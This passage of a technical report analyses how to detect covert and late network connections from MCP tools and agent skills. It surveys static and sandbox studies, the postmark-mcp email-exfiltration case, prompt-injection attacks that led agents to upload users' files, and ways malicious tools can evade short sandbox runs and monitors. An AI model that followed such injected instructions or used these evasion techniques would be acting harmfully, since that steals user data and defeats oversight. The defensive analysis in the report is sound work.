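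### Innocent and harmful causes that look alike

Each kind of late traffic in the table below could be routine or harmful. Turning off the likely innocent cause can help an operator tell which. If the connection still appears, something else is responsible. If it stops, the innocent explanation is more likely but not certain, because an attacker's code can obey the same settings.

| Traffic after the result | Possible innocent cause | Possible harmful cause | A way to check the innocent cause |
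|---|---|---|---|
| A brief exchange with `huggingface.co` | A freshness check on a cached file | Malicious code looks for new instructions in a repository | Start the process in offline mode |
| Small, regular messages to an unfamiliar host | A telemetry heartbeat | Malware reports to its operator | Turn telemetry off |
| A long download from a storage host | A streamed dataset, or a cancelled job that is still running | Malicious code downloads more code | Download the data in full and restart the container |
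| A connection to a new host when the model loads | A changed storage host, or a format conversion | Code from the model repository sends data out | Load a complete local copy in offline mode |
| A large upload to Hugging Face | The tool saves its results in the user's bucket | Malicious code copies the comments to a stranger's account | Look for the new files in the user's account |
| A connection that stays open after the operator withdraws the permission | A library keeps it for reuse | Malicious code keeps it open to send data later | Restart the container without the permission and watch for new attempts |

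## What reviewing a tool before it runs can establish

Freshness checks, heartbeats and malicious uploads all come from instructions in a program, so an operator can look for them before the program runs. Static review, which means judging a tool from its manifest, description or code, can find a good deal, but there is a mathematical limit to what it can rule out.

### Why no checker can settle every case

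Suppose someone has written a perfect checker. Given the code of any program, it always works out correctly, in a finite time, whether that program will ever connect to `example.com`. Now take any other program, Q, that has no network access, and wrap it like this:

```python
run(Q)                    # may finish, or may run forever
connect("example.com")
```

The wrapped program reaches its second line, which opens the connection, only if Q finishes. The checker's answer about the connection would therefore also show whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

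Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Connecting to `example.com`, or to any other host, is such a property if a program's connections count as part of its output.

The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real container has finite memory, so in principle a reviewer could check every state it can reach, but there are far too many to check in practice.

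A more ordinary obstacle is that a program's behaviour can depend on information outside its code. For example, the storage host that `fetch_model` downloads from appears only in the server's redirect, so a reviewer could read every line of the tool without finding it.

### What a reviewer can still do

The theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but many programs are easy to judge. For example, a word-counting script will not connect to anything if it contains no network code and can't start other programs or load new code.

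A cautious analyser can report "may connect" whenever it can't rule out a connection, which is called over-approximation. Done strictly, this never misses a connection, but it raises false alarms. It would clear the word counter but flag the tool that sorts the customer comments, even if the operator always ran that tool offline, because the library that loads the model also contains code for contacting Hugging Face. For `fetch_model`, which follows redirects, it might report "may connect to any host", which is true but doesn't help in writing an allowlist.

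A partial check looks for specific signs, such as a call to a web library or a hostname in the text. It takes little effort and is often useful, but a clean result means only that those signs were absent.

The operator can also refuse any code that the analyser can't handle, such as a compiled program without its source or a script that downloads and runs more code. Linux takes this approach with eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, for example to record or block connections. The kernel loads an eBPF program only if its checker can show that the program is safe, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

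### What three large studies counted

Three research groups have applied partial checks to thousands of public tools. Two of their headline figures are close to 10% but measure different things.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with what their code does. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, but 2,170 of the tools had no description, which left 17,030 to check.

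Their program, DCIChecker, gathers a tool's main function and the helper functions it calls, up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as web requests. It then asks a language model whether the description is consistent with the code and, separately, whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt has the model weigh the arguments for each. In a sample of real tools the researchers checked by hand, asking only whether the two were consistent caught just 47% of the mismatches. Asking only whether they were inconsistent caught all of them, but about one in five of the alarms was false.

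DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93% of the collection, for mismatches between their descriptions and their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Three quarters of the mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, and the most common kind was a described function that the code didn't perform. The other quarter were undeclared side effects, which include hidden uploads but also unexpected file changes and heavy disk use. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. That is covert egress as this report uses the term, but most of the 1,907 cases don't involve it.

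To measure the errors, Shi and colleagues checked 400 tools by hand, half of them flagged and half not. Eight of the 200 flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the 200 unflagged tools had one. They calculate that DCIChecker catches 97% of mismatches, but that figure applies only to a sample that is half flagged. In the full collection, unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. If 2.5% of all unflagged tools contain a mismatch, as in the sample, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatched tools and caught roughly 83% of the total. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between two thirds and 94%.

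The other two groups studied agent skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts the agent can run. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that do more than the user's request requires. One skill in their collection tracks and charts periods of focused work. Its instructions also have the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the machine's network settings and command history. A user who asks only to see the chart has authorised none of this, although another user might want the report sent. The ToolHive permission profile described earlier can't distinguish between these two requests because it has no field for the task.

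SkillScope first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, then uses a language model to flag those that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. This stage is designed to err towards flagging too many actions. On a labelled sample, it flagged 281 of 289 excessive actions, with 129 false alarms. It missed eight, so it is not strictly an over-approximation.

The system then writes user requests that should trigger each suspect action and runs the skill twice in an isolated environment, once with the action and once without. It counts the action as over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it. Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 had at least one suspect action, and the runs confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total.

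Those 6,590 cases therefore came from running the skills as well as reading them. Wu and colleagues measured how much the runs contributed, using 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged. The full system raised six false alarms and missed five cases. When a model judged whether actions were necessary without seeing any runs, false alarms rose to 25 and misses to 18.

At a rate of six false alarms per 100 harmless skills, more than half of the 6,590 would be false. A separate hand check of 300 confirmed skills gives a better estimate, with about 94% of the findings correct. The researchers did this check themselves. By their counts, 5,092 of the 6,590 skills had the excess only in their written instructions, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss about three quarters of them.

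An unnecessary action may still be harmless. More than half of the confirmed skills fell into a group that includes unnecessary commands and database queries, and the published breakdown does not separate network connections from other unnecessary actions.

In *Beyond Maliciousness* (October 2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues asked the broader question of what each skill could do with the access the agent already has. They scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August. A language model read every file in each listing and found evidence of network access in 31% and of shell commands in half. The 31% may understate how many skills could reach the network, since a shell command can also open a connection.

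Pandey and colleagues then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox and recorded outbound requests in 286, fewer than 5%. They treat this as a lower limit because one run uses only some of a skill's code. Several skills had a setup script that changed the agent's configuration, but no instruction mentioned the script, so the runs never started it. Someone reading the skill's files can find such a script, but code that could use the network may never do so. Most of the runs also had no control run to separate the skill's activity from the agent's.

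The study also shows that a reviewer can learn little from declarations. The skill format has an optional list of tools that the agent may use without asking the user. This list restricts nothing, although it looks like a permission list. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 included such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the files could do, usually running shell commands or accessing the network.

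Earlier studies of phone apps found the opposite problem, that developers asked for more permissions than their apps needed. Pandey and colleagues point out that a phone enforces its permissions, so an app can't use one that its developer forgot to request. A skill's author can forget to declare network access and never notice, because the skill still works.

These figures come from a scanner built and run by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers. The researchers don't report what share of the scanner's alarms were correct. When they scanned 89 listings again, the verdict on malicious intent stayed the same for 84% of them. They also read in full 140 listings with a benign verdict and found no missed threats.

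| Study | What it counted | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A tool's description and code disagree | 9.93% of 19,200 MCP tools | The description may simply be out of date |
| Wu and colleagues | An action goes beyond the user's request | 9.6% of 68,312 skills | The action may be unnecessary but harmless |
| Pandey and colleagues | The files suggest network access | 31% of 6,309 skills | The skill may need the network, or never use it |
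| Pandey and colleagues | The scanner judges a skill malicious or suspicious | 5.4% of 6,309 skills | The verdict is a model's score, and the skill may have harmed nobody |

These shares shouldn't be added together or compared as rival estimates, because a tool can have network access and still have an accurate description and a good reason for every connection. None of the studies counted late connections. A reviewer can look for their likely causes, such as background threads and programs that outlive the call, but these studies didn't measure how often public tools contain them.

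### Reading and running the same nine servers

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested static and dynamic analysis on the same nine MCP servers, which other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The static part of their program searches code for keywords and patterns, such as a command that starts another program. The dynamic part runs the server in a container, sends it hostile input and uses eBPF to record what the server does.

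The static part flagged both of the Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript ones. The dynamic part flagged all nine.

All seven failures occurred because the static part could not analyse JavaScript, so they are much weaker evidence against static review than seven independent failures would be. A version that could read JavaScript might have flagged all seven. Rice's theorem does not explain the result, since it applies to Python just as much as to JavaScript.

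The perfect score from running the servers is also weak evidence, because all nine were vulnerable and a detector that flagged everything would have scored the same. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to deliberately malicious tools. The monitor may have been recording something these servers share, such as how they start up, more than their flaws.

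The test does show that an operator needs to know which files a scanner can read. All seven JavaScript servers had a static score of 0.0, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that they were safe. DCIChecker, too, handles only Python, the language of nearly 40% of working MCP servers according to Shi and colleagues.

The reviewed code also has to be the code that will run. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that a deployed server can differ from its public listing because it runs another version, sits behind additional software or has settings its operator changed. Users usually cannot check for these differences when the server is on someone else's machine.

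### What users catch when they approve an action

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, which makes the user the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic says users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users were wrong. Most of the requests were presumably routine, and a careful user would have approved those too. Judging how careful users were would require knowing how many requests were dangerous and how many of those they approved.

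Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%. It also describes an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

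Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would matter less to them than in their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that an operator shouldn't count on permission prompts to stop a dangerous action.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected plans only because they wanted something different, but rejecting a plan suggests that they had read it.

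An approval prompt for `fetch_model` also normally can't list the hosts the tool will contact, because MCP's tool definitions have no field for destinations. If the tool starts a background thread that connects ten minutes later, that connection doesn't trigger a new prompt.

Sometimes code runs before the user can decide whether to allow it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three such flaws in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a project folder could include a settings file containing a command, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

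### The email tool that changed after approval

The Postmark case mentioned earlier shows what can happen when a tool changes after a sound review. ActiveCampaign, which owns the email service Postmark, maintains an official Postmark MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, a developer copied that code and published it under the same name, `postmark-mcp`, on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its server on npm.

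The early versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email. Recipients couldn't see the address, and the agent received the usual confirmation that the email had been sent. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

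The harmful line arrived within about two days of the package's first release, according to dates from the security company Snyk. The first version appeared on September 15, 2025, and the last one, 1.0.18, on September 17. That is much faster than the accounts from Koi and Postmark suggest. Both describe a developer who built up trust over 15 versions, and Koi writes of tools that are legitimate for months before they turn malicious. Because the earlier versions came out so close together, their number was very little evidence of a reliable record. The package was gone from npm by September 25.

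The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads. Koi assumed that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and estimated that 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and a download doesn't show that anyone sent email with the package. Removing the package from npm didn't protect people who had already installed it, because their copies kept adding the extra address.

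The blind copy left through Postmark's own servers, so the update required no change to the tool's network permission. A manifest that named only Postmark's host would have been accurate before and after the update.

An egress log would have shown a connection to the declared host, during the call, for a purpose the user had approved. Only the extra recipient inside the request was hidden, and finding it required reading the code, decrypting the request or checking Postmark's email records.

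Anthropic describes a similar leak in its own product, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent's allowlist included Anthropic's servers, which it needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use an attacker's access key to upload a user's documents to the attacker's account on those same servers. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that inspects requests to its servers and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. The company now treats each domain on an allowlist as permission to use everything the domain offers, which for an email service includes sending a message to anyone.

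### Pinned versions, signed builds and reviewed updates

Static review could have caught `postmark-mcp`. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have revealed a single new line containing an unfamiliar email address. Koi, which sells software that watches packages for such changes, says its system flagged this version. Comparing two versions is far easier than working out everything a program might do, because the reviewer can concentrate on what is new.

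Security teams usually combine this kind of comparison with two other measures. They pin the package to one exact release, so the computer doesn't install later ones until someone approves them. They also require signed builds, in which a cryptographic signature shows who produced the package and that nobody has altered it since.

A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would never have received the harmful line, but someone who first installed the package a day later could have pinned the harmful version. A signature would not have exposed the line, because the developer who added it also published the package and could have signed it. Users could have detected the impersonation only if they had checked specifically for Postmark's signature. Waiting two weeks before installing any new package would have been enough on its own, since this one disappeared after about ten days.

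Pinning also has to cover the packages a tool depends on. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills with dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. Any of those skills could change without an edit by its author. The same applies to `fetch_model` if it downloads the latest version of a model, because a model repository can contain code. A pinned tool also misses security fixes until someone has reviewed them. Many teams don't have time for this, and may end up approving updates as routinely as users approve permission prompts.

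Users cannot pin remote servers. Anthropic points out that a user can read and pin a tool that runs on their own machine, but the operator of a hosted MCP server can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the services in its own directory. It advises users to treat all others as untrusted and to try them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage.

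## Sandbox runs that compare declared and observed connections

Running a tool with fake data in a closed environment can also show which connections it attempts, and a tester can compare these with what the tool declares. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for MCP servers. The first prototype ran only tools in WebAssembly, a portable program format, and searched their printed text for signs of network use. The current version, SandScope, also runs ordinary servers, and the researchers tried it on a hundred popular code repositories.

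### How SandScope runs a server

SandScope takes the place of the MCP client. In its more thorough mode, a run goes roughly like this:

1. It puts marker values, known as canaries, in an environment variable and a file that the server can read. Each is a distinctive string that is very unlikely to turn up by chance. It then starts the server.
2. It asks for the list of tools and records their names, descriptions and schemas.
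3. It ranks the tools and skips any that look destructive.
4. For each tool it has chosen, it builds the smallest set of arguments that fits the schema, with another marker among them. For `fetch_model`, this would be one string in place of a model's name.
5. It calls the tools and searches the results for the markers, both as plain text and in simple encodings such as base64.

If a marker appears in a tool's result, data from the environment, a file or an argument has reached text that the language model will read. In one repository, a tool for inspecting the environment returned the marker from the environment variable. Checking for markers tests for leaked secrets but doesn't show whether the server made any outbound connections.

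SandScope notes a network request if the server's output mentions one. If the tester turns on a network monitor or an operating-system rule that restricts outbound traffic, SandScope also records the host and port of each refused connection. With neither turned on, a server can connect without leaving any trace in the results.

Refusing connections keeps the test safe, but it also changes what the tool does. If the sandbox refused `fetch_model`'s first connection to `huggingface.co`, the tool would never contact the storage hosts or finish a download. Code that runs only after a successful download wouldn't run either, and that code is a likely source of late connections.

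Made-up arguments can have the same effect. In another of the repositories, SandScope passed a tool a marker instead of a code repository's name. The server tried to carry out the request, failed, and returned the marker in its reply. `fetch_model` would presumably do much the same if given the name of a model that doesn't exist.

### How many servers would run

Tan and colleagues ranked MCP repositories on GitHub by stars, removed repositories such as documentation and client libraries, and kept the top 100. SandScope could identify something to run in 91 of them, and it completed a basic scan of 35. Of the other 56, 19 failed to build, 31 failed at startup or during the opening exchange of messages, and six failed or timed out during a call.

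SandScope scanned 28 of the 42 dedicated MCP servers but only seven of the 49 repositories that just contained some MCP code. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a separate analysis of MCP tools, warns that sandbox checks may fail when credentials or network services are missing, or when a behaviour takes a long time to appear.

These failures probably bias the sample. A server that needs an account with an outside service is harder to start automatically and more likely to use the network. The 35 successes may therefore include too few of the servers whose connections matter most.

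The researchers then ran the more thorough mode on those 35 servers. It worked on 33, and the comparison of declared and observed traffic covers those.

### What the servers declared and what they did

SandScope uses a classifier, rather than a network manifest, to determine which servers declare network use. The classifier gives each tool labels such as "network access" or "browser automation", based mainly on the tool's name, description and schema. A server counts as declaring network use if at least one of its tools has a label that implies contact with outside services.

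This test is looser than comparing connections with a list of hosts. `fetch_model` would count as declaring network use because its description mentions downloads, so a connection to any host would match the declaration.

| | Network activity observed | None observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network use declared | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| No network use declared | 4 | 10 | 14 |

In this sample, whether a server declared network use did not predict whether it showed network activity. Activity appeared in five of the 19 servers that declared network use (26%) and four of the 14 that did not (29%).

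That is weak evidence that declarations are useless. With so few servers, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 49% in the first group and 12% to 55% in the second. The order would reverse if the classifier had overlooked a network tool in just one of the four undeclared cases, since the rates would then be six out of 20 (30%) and three out of 13 (23%).

In the 14 servers that declared network use but showed none, many functions that use the network probably never ran, because each run tried only one set of calls, with minimal arguments and no real accounts. Tan and colleagues treat these cases as capabilities that the run did not exercise rather than as false declarations.

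"Observed" here covers refused connections as well as output that mentions a request or an attempt to make one. The published table doesn't separate these, so it doesn't establish that nine servers opened connections.

The four undeclared cases are probably the most useful result, because they make up nearly half of the nine servers with any network activity and are few enough to check by hand. The cause might be an incomplete description, a tool registered in a way that SandScope couldn't read, or a classifier error.

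### A configuration tool that tried to connect

Tan and colleagues looked more closely at one of these undeclared cases. They called a desktop configuration tool, and nothing in its recovered description suggested that it used the network. During the run, the monitor recorded refused connections to an outside host that provides support for a browser.

This traffic could have come from a browser component checking for an update or from unwanted activity. The sandbox refused the connections, so no data was exchanged that could have shown which. The researchers don't name the repository or the host, and they don't claim to have found a vulnerability. The tool also returned local configuration or diagnostic information to the client, but the researchers found no marker linking this text to a planted secret.

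The tool's description gave reviewers no reason to expect a connection, but a user could have found it by running the tool once behind a firewall rule that logs refused connections.

### Two beacons that SandScope missed

SandScope did less well with programs that connected quietly. The researchers wrote or assembled 30 small test programs in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript, and labelled each with the correct result. SandScope flagged 16 of the 18 programs that should have produced a finding and none of the 12 that shouldn't.

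The two programs SandScope missed, one written in Go and one in Rust, imitated a beacon, the signal malware sends to the machine that controls it. Neither used MCP. SandScope missed them because nothing in their output matched its rules for identifying network requests. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that SandScope can't infer hidden network behaviour unless the output reveals it or something monitors the network.

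SandScope missed two of the 18 programs, but most of the 16 it caught leaked data into text that it was already reading. A real beacon does not need to print a message about its connections. The two misses are therefore more informative about covert egress than the overall score, and they suggest that testers should always keep the network monitor on.

### Why the run has to continue after the result

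A monitor can record a late connection only if it is still running when the connection opens. Let D be the delay between the tool's result and the connection, and let W be the time that monitoring continues after the result. The run can record the connection only if

D ≤ W.

If monitoring stops when the result arrives, W is zero, and the run misses every connection that opens later. It might record a connection that opened during the call and stayed open, but not the data sent over it afterwards. Repeating the run doesn't help if the delay is always the same. If `fetch_model` contacts an unfamiliar host ten minutes after each download, a hundred runs that each end after one minute will all miss that connection.

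SandScope stops when it reaches its call limit or a timeout, and Tan and colleagues describe no monitoring after that. It might still detect a late connection from one tool while calling the next, but it has little time to do so. Half of the successful basic scans finished within 3.2 seconds, and 95% within 24.2 seconds. A test this short doesn't show whether the ten servers with no declared or observed network use would make connections hours later.

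For traffic that repeats, such as a telemetry heartbeat, the chance of catching it also depends on the interval between messages, P. If monitoring starts at a random point in the cycle and lasts for time W, the chance of recording at least one message is W/P, up to a maximum of 1. A one-minute window has a 10% chance of catching a message that goes out every ten minutes. Ten independent runs would raise this to about 65%, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. But if the tool starts its timer when it returns the result, the first message always comes ten minutes later and all ten runs miss it, so one long run is safer than many short ones.

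A long enough observation window is necessary but may not be sufficient. Some code activates only when a particular file is present, a second request arrives or a certain date is reached, so a longer window won't help if that condition is never met.

### How long other sandboxes watch

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agent skills on a much larger scale in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. They ran 4,287 suspicious skills for up to 60 seconds each in Docker containers with fake credentials and a packet recorder. They used these runs and a manual review to confirm that 157 were malicious.

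One of those skills posed as a presentation tool. Every 30 seconds, it ran code that connected to an outside machine and gave whoever controlled that machine access to the user's computer. A one-minute run is long enough to catch a connection attempted that often, but the same test would have missed it if the skill's author had chosen a ten-minute interval and delayed the first attempt.

The researchers then examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that the runs had not confirmed as malicious. They found dormant triggers that hadn't fired within the 60 seconds in 93.2% of them, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. These figures are a good reason to distrust a clean result from a short run. They don't measure how many connections occur late, because a trigger can depend on something other than time, and they don't show how many of the dormant triggers were harmful.

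Studies of ordinary malware seem to support short runs. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021), in *Does Every Second Count?*, ran 100,000 Windows programs, most of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Of the code that ran at all, 98% had run within the first two minutes. Higher Education Press' *Optimizing sandbox execution time to improve cyber threat intelligence collection* (2026) describes a newer study of 111,747 malware samples, in which more than 90% of the useful information appeared within three minutes. The chance of learning something new was 9.2% after three minutes and 5.6% after ten, and the researchers recommend running a sample for three to five minutes.

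Those studies mostly examined how long it takes to recognise what kind of malware a program is. Finding every host it contacts can take much longer. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that ran samples for up to an hour, in which only 23.6% of the communication endpoints appeared in the first five minutes. A program can contact a new address every few minutes by running the same code again, so this result is consistent with the 98% figure.

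MCP servers can also run much longer than most malware. Of the malware samples that ran properly, 81% finished in under ten minutes. An MCP server may wait for requests all day, which gives its background threads far more time to connect.

Some sandboxes shorten the wait by changing the program's clock. If the program asks to sleep for ten minutes, the sandbox lets it continue immediately and moves the clock forward. Küchler and colleagues sent a harmless test program to security companies and found that four of the 32 sandboxes that ran it shortened its sleeps by this or a similar method. Shortening sleeps could expose a simple delayed connection in seconds, but it won't help if the program is waiting for an event or checks the time with an outside server.

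The client can also end a run too early if it shuts the server down as soon as it has its result, since this may kill the process that would have connected later. The tester has to leave the client connected and the server running for the whole window.

Short windows mainly save time. Running each of Liu and colleagues' 4,287 skills for half an hour, one after another, would take 89 days. Idle containers need little computing power, though, so many could run at once. An operator checking one tool before installing it doesn't have this problem.

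### Recording requests that are allowed through

A tester can record a tool's requests while letting them through. Zhang, Fu and colleagues described GrantBox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026). GrantBox is a sandbox with a logger that intercepts the web requests MCP servers send to outside services. They built it to test whether agents misuse the access their tools give them.

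GrantBox includes ten real servers with 122 tools for tasks such as email, databases and cloud services. The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and hid malicious instructions in the material the agents handled. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time, averaged over four language models and two ways of running the agent.

GrantBox has two advantages over SandScope for studying connections. Its tools do realistic work with real services, so a request can succeed and lead to further requests. Its logger can also record the operation a tool requested from a service, including the parameters, whereas SandScope records only the host and port of a refused connection. With that detail, an investigator might have spotted the extra recipient that `postmark-mcp` added to each email.

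Zhang and colleagues don't compare the logged requests with what the tools declared. They report how often an agent followed a malicious instruction, but not how many connections were undeclared or late. An HTTP logger can also miss DNS lookups and direct database connections, because they aren't HTTP requests.

Monitoring in the kernel covers more kinds of traffic. The eBPF monitor that Huang and colleagues used needs a privileged container, which has much more access to the host machine than an ordinary one, so the monitor is best run on a machine with nothing else on it.

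| Method | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SandScope | Refused hosts and ports, and requests that the output mentions | Silent connections, if nothing monitors or restricts the network |
| GrantBox's request logger | Web requests and their parameters | DNS lookups and other traffic that isn't a web request |
| eBPF monitor | Connections of many kinds, and the process behind them | The content of encrypted requests, unless it also reads the data before encryption |
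| Packet recorder | Packets of every kind, including DNS lookups | The content of encrypted requests, and which process sent them |

### Which connections the tool caused

A log may contain connections unrelated to the tool, such as the agent's calls to its language model or package downloads as the sandbox starts. The system in *MalSkillBench* (2026) excludes traffic to the agent's model provider. It also traces every process the agent starts, directly or through another program, which is useful when a tool leaves a second program running.

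A control run is a more general solution. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task with and without a skill and discards effects that occur both times. It does this in an ordinary environment and again in one containing bait, such as a fake credential that the task doesn't need. If data is sent out only when both the skill and the bait are present, the comparison shows that the skill caused the transfer and the bait triggered it.

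Li and colleagues also mark a result "unresolved", rather than a pass, if the run doesn't reach the behaviour they want to test. Similarly, the system in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports "inconclusive" when a run times out or the monitoring is incomplete. A label like this would make SandScope's ten quiet servers easier to interpret.

### A longer test for `fetch_model`

None of these systems was designed to find late connections, but an operator can combine their methods. A test of `fetch_model` could go like this:

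1. Start the container on a separate machine with fake customer comments and no real credentials. Record its packets and the processes that open connections.
2. Leave the server running for an hour without calling the tool. This is the control run.
3. Start a fresh copy and have it download a small, real model. Allow the hosts that the download needs, and log and refuse everything else.
4. Note when the result arrives, then leave the client connected and the server running for another hour.
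5. Shut the server down, but keep recording until the container has stopped, because some programs send queued data as they exit.

If a connection appears after the download but not in the control run, the call probably caused it. Repeating both runs would help rule out coincidence. If a connection appears in both runs, it is more likely to come from the server's normal background activity, which may still be undeclared.

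The operator should record the observation window along with the result. The test can support a claim such as "no new connections in the hour after one download." Detecting a connection that opens after three hours, or only after the tenth download, would still require continuous monitoring while people use the tool.

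## How to detect a connection made after the task has ended

Continuous monitoring soon produces more connection records than anyone can read. To find the connections made after a task has ended, an operator needs a precise rule that includes time, which manifests leave out.

### A rule with a time limit

Suppose a container k opens a connection to a destination d at time t. For each task i that k has worked on, let sᵢ be the time the tool call started, eᵢ the task end, and Dᵢ the set of destinations declared for that task. Let g be a short grace period, such as five seconds, for requests that are still finishing when the result arrives. The connection is expected only if some task i on k satisfies both conditions:

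sᵢ ≤ t ≤ eᵢ + g and d ∈ Dᵢ.

The first condition concerns time and the second concerns the destination. Either can hold or fail, which gives four cases:

| Destination | Time | Allowlist | Rule with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | During the task | Permits | Expected |
| Undeclared | During the task | Blocks | Flags |
| Declared | After the task | Permits | Flags |
| Undeclared | After the task | Blocks | Flags |

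An allowlist checks only whether d is in Dᵢ, regardless of t, so it permits a connection to `huggingface.co` ten hours after the download as well as during it. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) makes the same criticism of existing kernel-level controls for agents: once a policy permits a destination, every process it covers can connect there for as long as the policy is loaded.

The rule works best when each task has its own container. If a server answers a call every few seconds, there may be no moment that counts as "after the task", because a connection left over from one call falls within the time allowed for the next. Formats like ToolHive's make this worse, because Dᵢ is the same for every tool in the container.

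A malicious server could also delay its result to keep the time window open. The operator can set a maximum task length, after which the monitor treats the task as over even if no result has arrived.

### Late data on an older connection

A connection that opened before the task ended can still carry data hours later, because web libraries often keep connections open for reuse. The monitor therefore has to count the bytes on each connection as well as record when it opened.

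Detection requires at least two readings of the number of bytes sent, one at the end of the grace period and one later. If that number has grown by more than a small allowance, and no other task accounts for the traffic, the connection has carried late data. The allowance covers the short messages that two machines exchange when they close an encrypted connection.

To show whether a connection sent data after the task ended, a monitor must record the bytes sent near the task end as well as the final total. For example, a connection that stays open for half an hour and sends 43 KB might have sent all of it during the download, or 3 KB during the download and 40 KB afterwards.

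Gopalakrishna demonstrated the problem using a filter that inspected only the first request on each connection. The test program sent a harmless request, waited for the reply, and then sent a made-up card number over the same connection. The filter let the number through with all three encryption setups tested. A second version of the filter, which inspected everything the program wrote, blocked the number each time. Byte counts would have shown that the connection was still in use, but not what it carried.

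### What a monitor can decide while the tool runs

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far, but not on what it will do later or what it would have done with different data. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it.

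One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program the next time it tries to send a message.

The late-connection rule also depends only on information available when the container tries to connect, namely which calls have started, which results have arrived and the current time. The monitor doesn't have to predict when a running task will end, only check that it hasn't ended yet. It can keep a list of current tasks, adding each task when its call starts and removing it g seconds after its result arrives. It then flags any connection to a destination that no task on the list declares.

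*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of a second. One of the paper's example policies forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by counting the time and blocking logins. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of a request. A monitor can't enforce that one, because the violation happens when the time runs out, which the monitor can't prevent.

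The late-connection rule resembles the login policy because both have the monitor block an action after a certain time. The rule for older connections should take the same form. A monitor can enforce "send no data after the grace period" more easily than "close every connection by the end of the grace period", because it can block a packet but can't make the tool close a connection.

For a monitor to work in practice, Schneider says, it must see every relevant event, and the program it watches must not be able to tamper with it. Seeing every event is difficult because a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. The risk of tampering is a good reason to take the task times from the client rather than from a log that the tool writes inside its own container.

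### Why permitted traffic can still leak data

The rule can show that a connection was late or undeclared, but not whether an expected connection carried stolen data. Schneider's work explains why. Suppose `fetch_model` requests the parts of a model file in an unusual order. The order reveals something about the customer comments only if different comments would have produced a different order. A monitor sees only one run with one set of comments, so it can't make that comparison.

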